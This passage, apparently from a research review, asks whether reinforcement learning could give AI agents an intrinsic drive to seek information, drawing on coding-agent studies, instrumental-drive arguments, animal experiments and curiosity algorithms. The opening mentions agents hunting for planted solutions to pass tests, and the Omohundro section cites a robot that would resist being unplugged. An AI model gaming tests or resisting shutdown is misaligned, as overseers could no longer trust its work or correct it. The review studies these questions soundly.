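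Even clear cases of answer-hunting would not be evidence of a drive to seek information for its own sake, because the official fix is about the most useful thing an agent could read for passing the tests. These agents pursued useful information, which the agents that ignored planted solutions had failed to do.

Unnecessary reading is harder to identify. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) reports that a model told exactly where to make a change, and given a single attempt, needed only the code it had to edit. Adding outlines of the surrounding code didn't improve its results. But an agent normally has to find where to make the change first, and reading an irrelevant file helps it rule out one place. Reading a file is unnecessary only if the agent could have known beforehand that the file wouldn't affect its edit.

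### What human work supplied and what reward added

These agents could already investigate software before the reinforcement learning in these studies began. At the start of the LEGO-RL run, the model explored several files before editing and ran the project's tests in 85% of attempts. Its pretraining included a great deal of human writing and code, but its developers had also trained it further, so this initial behavior doesn't show how much it learned from human data.

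Golubev and colleagues give an example from a model they had not yet trained. It planned to reproduce an error, find the cause, fix it, verify the fix and run the existing tests. But it couldn't carry out the plan in the required format, because it issued several commands at once, which the agent program couldn't process. The plan also came partly from the prompt, which recommended exploring the repository first and called reproducing the error "USUALLY A VERY GOOD FIRST STEP".

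Imitation can supply most of a coding agent's skill. Song and colleagues started with a model that solved 6.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Training it to copy successful runs by two stronger language models raised this to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%. As the model copied more examples, its average run shortened from about 115 turns to 94. Reinforcement learning made runs longer again, mainly because the model ran more commands and made more edits.

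Agents also learn how much to read from the runs they imitate. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compares models trained on two sets of runs, and the models whose training runs contained less rereading also reread fewer files on new problems. *Antares* (2026) deliberately splits the training of a model that finds security flaws into two stages. The model first learns how to explore a repository from recorded searches, and reinforcement learning then directs that skill towards finding flaws.

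In these projects, reward mostly adjusted how much the agents used methods they already had. All of the projects started from models trained on human text, so they can't show whether reward alone would have taught an agent to read before editing, as it taught Wang and colleagues' small network to pull the eleventh arm first.

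## The argument from learned exploration to a drive, and the objections

A more general argument holds that reward could do more than adjust existing habits of investigation, and could create a drive to seek information. It has three steps:

1. Information helps an agent achieve most goals.
2. Training on many tasks reinforces whatever helps across those tasks.
3. A network trained this way may therefore seek information whatever its task, even when the information is useless.

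Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Any task in which finding something out increases reward, such as the eleven-armed bandit, supports step 1. Step 2 requires networks that learn to explore from task reward alone and still explore when the goal changes, as DeepMind's AdA did. Only an agent that seeks information it can't use would support step 3.

### Why most agents would want information

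Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would develop the same few drives, whatever its goal. Even a chess-playing robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, which help with almost any goal.

Information isn't on that list, but Omohundro does predict that a system will have a strong drive to model itself. Changes a system makes to its own code will affect it for the rest of its existence, and a subtle mistake could change its goals, so it has good reason to understand itself in detail first. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), which set out the argument before the talk, also begins with drives for a system to model its own operation and to improve itself. This self-study is a means to an end, and the system would no longer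 have this reason for it once it knew enough to change its code safely.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended the argument to knowledge in general. Better knowledge tends to improve decisions, so agents with very different goals will tend to value "many kinds of information" as a means. But Bostrom adds that information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing to an agent that values it only as a means. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and an agent may prefer to know less if learning takes time or memory. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

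Bostrom sees no general reason to expect an agent to seek knowledge that is useless to it, and warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share the scientific curiosity that people associate with wisdom. So this argument supports step 1 but not step 3.

Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", which Omohundro uses for any tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. People don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so helps them achieve many other aims. Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect such a tendency to persist once it stops being useful.

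An agent that seeks information only because it is useful can still look insatiable. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check that there are 32, and keep checking. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do, even a tiny benefit is reason enough to continue. A small penalty for each check would stop it. The search agents that kept searching when searches carried no penalty could likewise have had either a drive for information or a purely practical interest in it.

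### What training on many tasks reinforces

Step 2 closely resembles an argument by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They propose that, all else equal, a network is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. For example, many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training on those tasks could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. They compare this to how humans evolved a desire for social approval, which correlated with reproductive success. The same reasoning should apply to information, which also helps with many tasks.

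For step 3, however, the network has to learn to seek information as a goal, not only as a means. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and others that shows how a similar shift can happen. An agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided more keys than boxes instead, the agent still collected keys efficiently, although it could not use most of them.

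An agent could come to overvalue information in the same way if information was nearly always useful in training. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because keys are objects the agent can see and pick up, while facts have little in common except that the agent didn't know them before. It's also possible that the agent learned a simple rule about picking up keys, much as an agent might learn to look first and then choose.

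Training discourages useless investigation more strongly when it happens more often and loses more reward. Suppose investigating always loses 1 point but gains 4 points only in some tasks. If it helps in 95% of tasks, an agent that always investigates averages 2.80 points per task, while one that investigates only when it helps averages 2.85, so training only weakly favours the more selective agent. If investigating helps in only half of the tasks, the averages are 1.00 and 1.50, and the selective agent has a clear advantage.

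A drive should therefore be most likely to emerge where information is nearly always useful or very easy to get. Ngo and colleagues expect that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many but not all accidental correlations. They also note that a network can learn a goal that is imperfectly correlated with reward, because it may also learn narrow exceptions for cases where the goal doesn't help. A network with a drive for information and such exceptions would behave almost ideally on its training tasks, and the drive would show only in situations the exceptions didn't cover.

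### Animals that like to know

Evolution gives some reason to think step 3 is possible. It resembles an outer training loop, since it selects animals for how well they reproduce, while the animals learn from more immediate rewards such as food. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that if people learn by maximising reward, evolution shaped their reward signals over millions of years, and it isn't obvious what those signals are based on. They could be based partly on information.

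In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka tested this with two thirsty monkeys. On each trial, a monkey chose between two coloured targets. One target led to a symbol that showed whether a large or a small amount of water would arrive a few seconds later, while the other led to a random symbol. The choice made no difference to the water, yet both monkeys came to prefer the informative target. Some of the dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information, as if information were a kind of reward.

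These monkeys didn't have to give anything up for the information. In 2015, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin tested whether monkeys would, by offering them gambles that differed in both the amount of water and whether the result was revealed early. The monkeys reliably gave up some water to find out the result early, although knowing it couldn't change what they received.

The random symbols rule out the possibility that the monkeys simply liked symbols. The monkeys may still have enjoyed good news more than they disliked bad news, and so might have wanted the pleasant surprises rather than the knowledge. Either way, they gave up reward for information that couldn't help them, which a perfect maximiser of water would not do.

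### Why a limited learner may need an appetite

In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto offered an explanation for why evolution would produce an animal that wastes water. They simulated animals in a small grid with two boxes. In one version, no food appeared in the boxes during the first half of an animal's life. The researchers tried many reward functions and measured how well each one kept the animals fed over a lifetime. The best ones rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Animals with these rewards practised opening the boxes before there was food inside, so they could feed themselves as soon as it arrived.

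An animal that knew food was coming and could plan far enough ahead would not need a reward for opening boxes. The extra reward made up for the learner's limits. By the same logic, a taste for information could help an agent that can't calculate what information is worth, even if it sometimes leads the agent to find out things it can't use.

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched for such tastes automatically. They wrote a programming language for curiosity rewards that could express several well-known bonuses and many new ones. Each program had at most seven operations. An outer search tried about 26,000 of the 52,000 valid programs, training an ordinary RL algorithm on the rewards each one produced.

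The best program had only five operations. It trained a network to guess the agent's action from what the agent saw next, and gave a large reward when the guess changed sharply from one moment to the next. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had proposed it before.

They then tried the best programs in quite different environments, including two with simulated robots, the ant and the hopper. The table gives one-standard-deviation confidence intervals for the average reward per episode.

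| Source of the curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Programs designed by researchers | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs came from a grid world that the agent saw as an image, yet on the robots they did about as well as published bonuses. This shows that one kind of curiosity can be useful in very different environments, which is what step 2 requires.

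The grid world search is weaker evidence for step 3. It scored programs by how many different squares the agent visited, so the researchers were selecting for exploration rather than success at a task. They had also decided in advance that the agent would have a curiosity reward.

Another part of the project comes closer to selecting curiosity for its usefulness. Alet and colleagues searched 2,500 ways of combining a curiosity reward with the real reward in a game about landing a spacecraft on the moon. When the curiosity reward is small, the best formula is roughly:

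$$\hat r_t\approx i_t^2+\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)i_t+\frac{t}{T}\,r_t$$

Here $i_t$ is the curiosity reward, $r_t$ is the game's reward, and $T$ is the length of the agent's life. The agent learns almost entirely from the curiosity reward at the start and almost entirely from the game's reward by the end. The researchers supplied the curiosity reward, but the game's reward favoured one that was strong early in life and then faded.

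In these examples, evolution and Alet and colleagues' search shaped a reward, which then had to guide a learner through situations that the outer process couldn't predict. In RL², by contrast, the outer loop shapes the network's behaviour directly. If training can teach the network when to pull an informative arm, the network doesn't also need to find pulling it rewarding. A drive to seek information seems more likely to emerge where tasks vary so much, or last so long, that no learned rule covers them.

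### Whether the value of information explains everything

A sceptic can accept steps 1 and 2 and reject step 3, because the value of information already explains why these agents explore.

A small drive, though, could be present without affecting most decisions. Suppose an agent values finding things out by some amount $v$, on top of what the information adds to its expected reward. If looking loses $c$ points, the agent should look when:

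$$\mathrm{VOI}+v>c$$

In the earlier example with two doors, a perfectly reliable look loses 1 point and is worth half a point to an agent that is 95% sure. An agent with no drive doesn't look, and neither does one with $v=0.3$, because $0.5+0.3=0.8$ is still less than 1. The two agents differ when the information is worthless, because the second will still give up as much as 0.3 points to look.

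Bostrom notes that the usual formula for the value of information assumes that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Behaviour that roughly matches the formula therefore doesn't prove the assumption. A mismatch doesn't disprove it either, because the agent may have miscalculated or followed a habit.

### A lifetime is too short to learn everything

Most agents would fail if they strongly sought information of every kind. Lu and colleagues explain why using entropy, which measures how many bits an agent needs to identify its environment. An agent that knows it is playing one of 1,024 arcade games needs at most 10 bits to identify the game. A robot that might have to work anywhere in the physical world would need more bits than it could practically gather, and an agent with limited memory couldn't store them all even if it did.

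They propose that designers choose a learning target, the part of the environment that the agent tries to learn about. Suppose an agent can toss any of eight coins with unknown biases and earns a point for each head. Identifying the best coin requires at most three bits of information, although the agent may need many tosses to get them, while learning every bias exactly would require infinitely many bits. An agent whose target was every bias would keep tossing bad coins to measure them more precisely, and would earn fewer points as a result.

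Training on task reward should therefore remove indiscriminate curiosity whenever investigating loses much reward. But this doesn't rule out a milder drive. People are curious without trying to learn everything, and in Alet and colleagues' formula, curiosity decreases as the agent ages. A drive could also favour the kinds of fact that were useful in training, though it would then be harder to distinguish from a well-trained skill.

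### Curiosity that ends with the answer

Many of the agents stopped investigating once they had an answer. Human curiosity often works the same way, so this doesn't necessarily count against a drive. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mug whose writing faces away from the viewer. Someone curious about the writing will turn the mug around, read it and lose interest.

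Psychologists call this specific curiosity. It leads a person directly towards the missing information and ends when they find it. Yet people also seek out new things to be curious about, for example by picking up a puzzle or a mystery novel. A novelty bonus instead rewards the agent for reaching a place, which encourages it to return, at least until the bonus wears off.

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with these properties. It moves around an 11 × 11 grid and never receives any reward. Each visit to the central square makes it curious about one of nine squares near the top, picked at random. It then follows a temporary set of values, $V_{\text{curious}}$, straight to that square, and these values disappear when it arrives. A second, permanent set of values, $V$, guides the agent the rest of the time. The agent updates $V$ with this error:

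$$\delta=R+\gamma V(x')-\left[V(x)+V_{\text{curious}}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the current square, $x'$ is the next one, and the reward $R$ is always zero. $V_{\text{curious}}$ is zero at the target and negative on the way there, so subtracting it raises the permanent value of squares where the agent is curious. Over 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the central square, where the agent's curiosity was triggered, gained the most value, while the squares that satisfied it gained little. The agent returned to the centre more and more directly.

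The researchers programmed the agent to become curious in the centre and told it where to find the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce such an agent. It does show that an agent can have a drive and still stop once it has an answer. The poking and searching experiments gave agents one question at a time, so they couldn't show whether an agent would go looking for another question. An agent with this kind of curiosity should choose a room with an unsolved puzzle over an otherwise identical room with a solved one, even when neither puzzle affects its reward.

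### Whether language agents have the machinery

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that researchers should judge curiosity by how a system works and not only by what it does. They require four things of a curious agent, plus a fifth if it works without a given problem:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
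3. It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve those predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context.
5. It decides for itself what is worth investigating.

For example, an agent studying a new material might generate several hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would predict the result of each experiment under each hypothesis, run the experiment most likely to distinguish between the hypotheses, and use the result to choose the next experiment.

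Several well-known language agents don't meet this standard. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, stores and reuses learned skills, but it has no component that scores its predictions about the world, so it can't choose actions to improve those predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues do find the first four features in WorldLLM, in which a language model keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment and earns reward for actions that help test them.

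One objection is that a model can learn within its context, since its predictions often improve as it reads more. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this learning can meet the first two requirements. But they argue that the model still chooses its actions to complete the task rather than to improve its predictions, and that it loses what it has learned when the context ends.

The point about memory is less convincing as a test for a drive, because a person who forgot everything overnight could still be curious during the day. The point about choosing actions matters more, but it is hard to settle for a network like RL². Its designers gave it no separate curiosity component, so we can't tell from the design whether training has produced something that has the same function.

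Amayuelas and colleagues allow for this. They call a system implicit when the relevant computation may be hidden inside the network. If nobody has tested such a system, they conclude only that nobody has shown it to be curious. They also say that meta-reinforcement learning complicates their argument, because it trains networks to learn during a task.

### Offering a network useless information

For implicit systems, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a behavioural test but don't run it. When several actions are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and this preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the agent's internal reward for learning. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys passed the first half of this test. The second half is hard to apply to a network trained only on task reward, because the experimenter would first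 have to find a signal inside the network that acts as a reward for learning.

Wu and colleagues' task with noisy tools comes close to testing whether a trained network will give up reward for useless information, since some tool calls couldn't change the best answer. On longer tasks, the outcome-rewarded network made slightly fewer calls on average than the best policy, but it could still have made a few useless calls and skipped some useful ones. The network had also trained on tasks where useless calls lowered its reward, so it could have learned to avoid them.

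A bandit version of the monkey experiment would be a cleaner test. Two arms would have the same chance of a reward on every pull. Just before the outcome, one arm would show a signal that revealed it, and the other would show a random signal. The network would first need to train on other tasks where such signals were useful, so that it could interpret them. If it then preferred the informative arm, the experimenter could gradually reduce that arm's reward to measure how much the network would give up for the information.

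A single network might prefer one arm by accident, so the experimenter would have to swap the signals between the arms and repeat the test with many networks. Even a consistent preference could mean that the network still expected the signal to help, as it had in training. The experimenter could check this by giving the network enough pulls to learn that the signal no longer helped and seeing whether the preference lasted.
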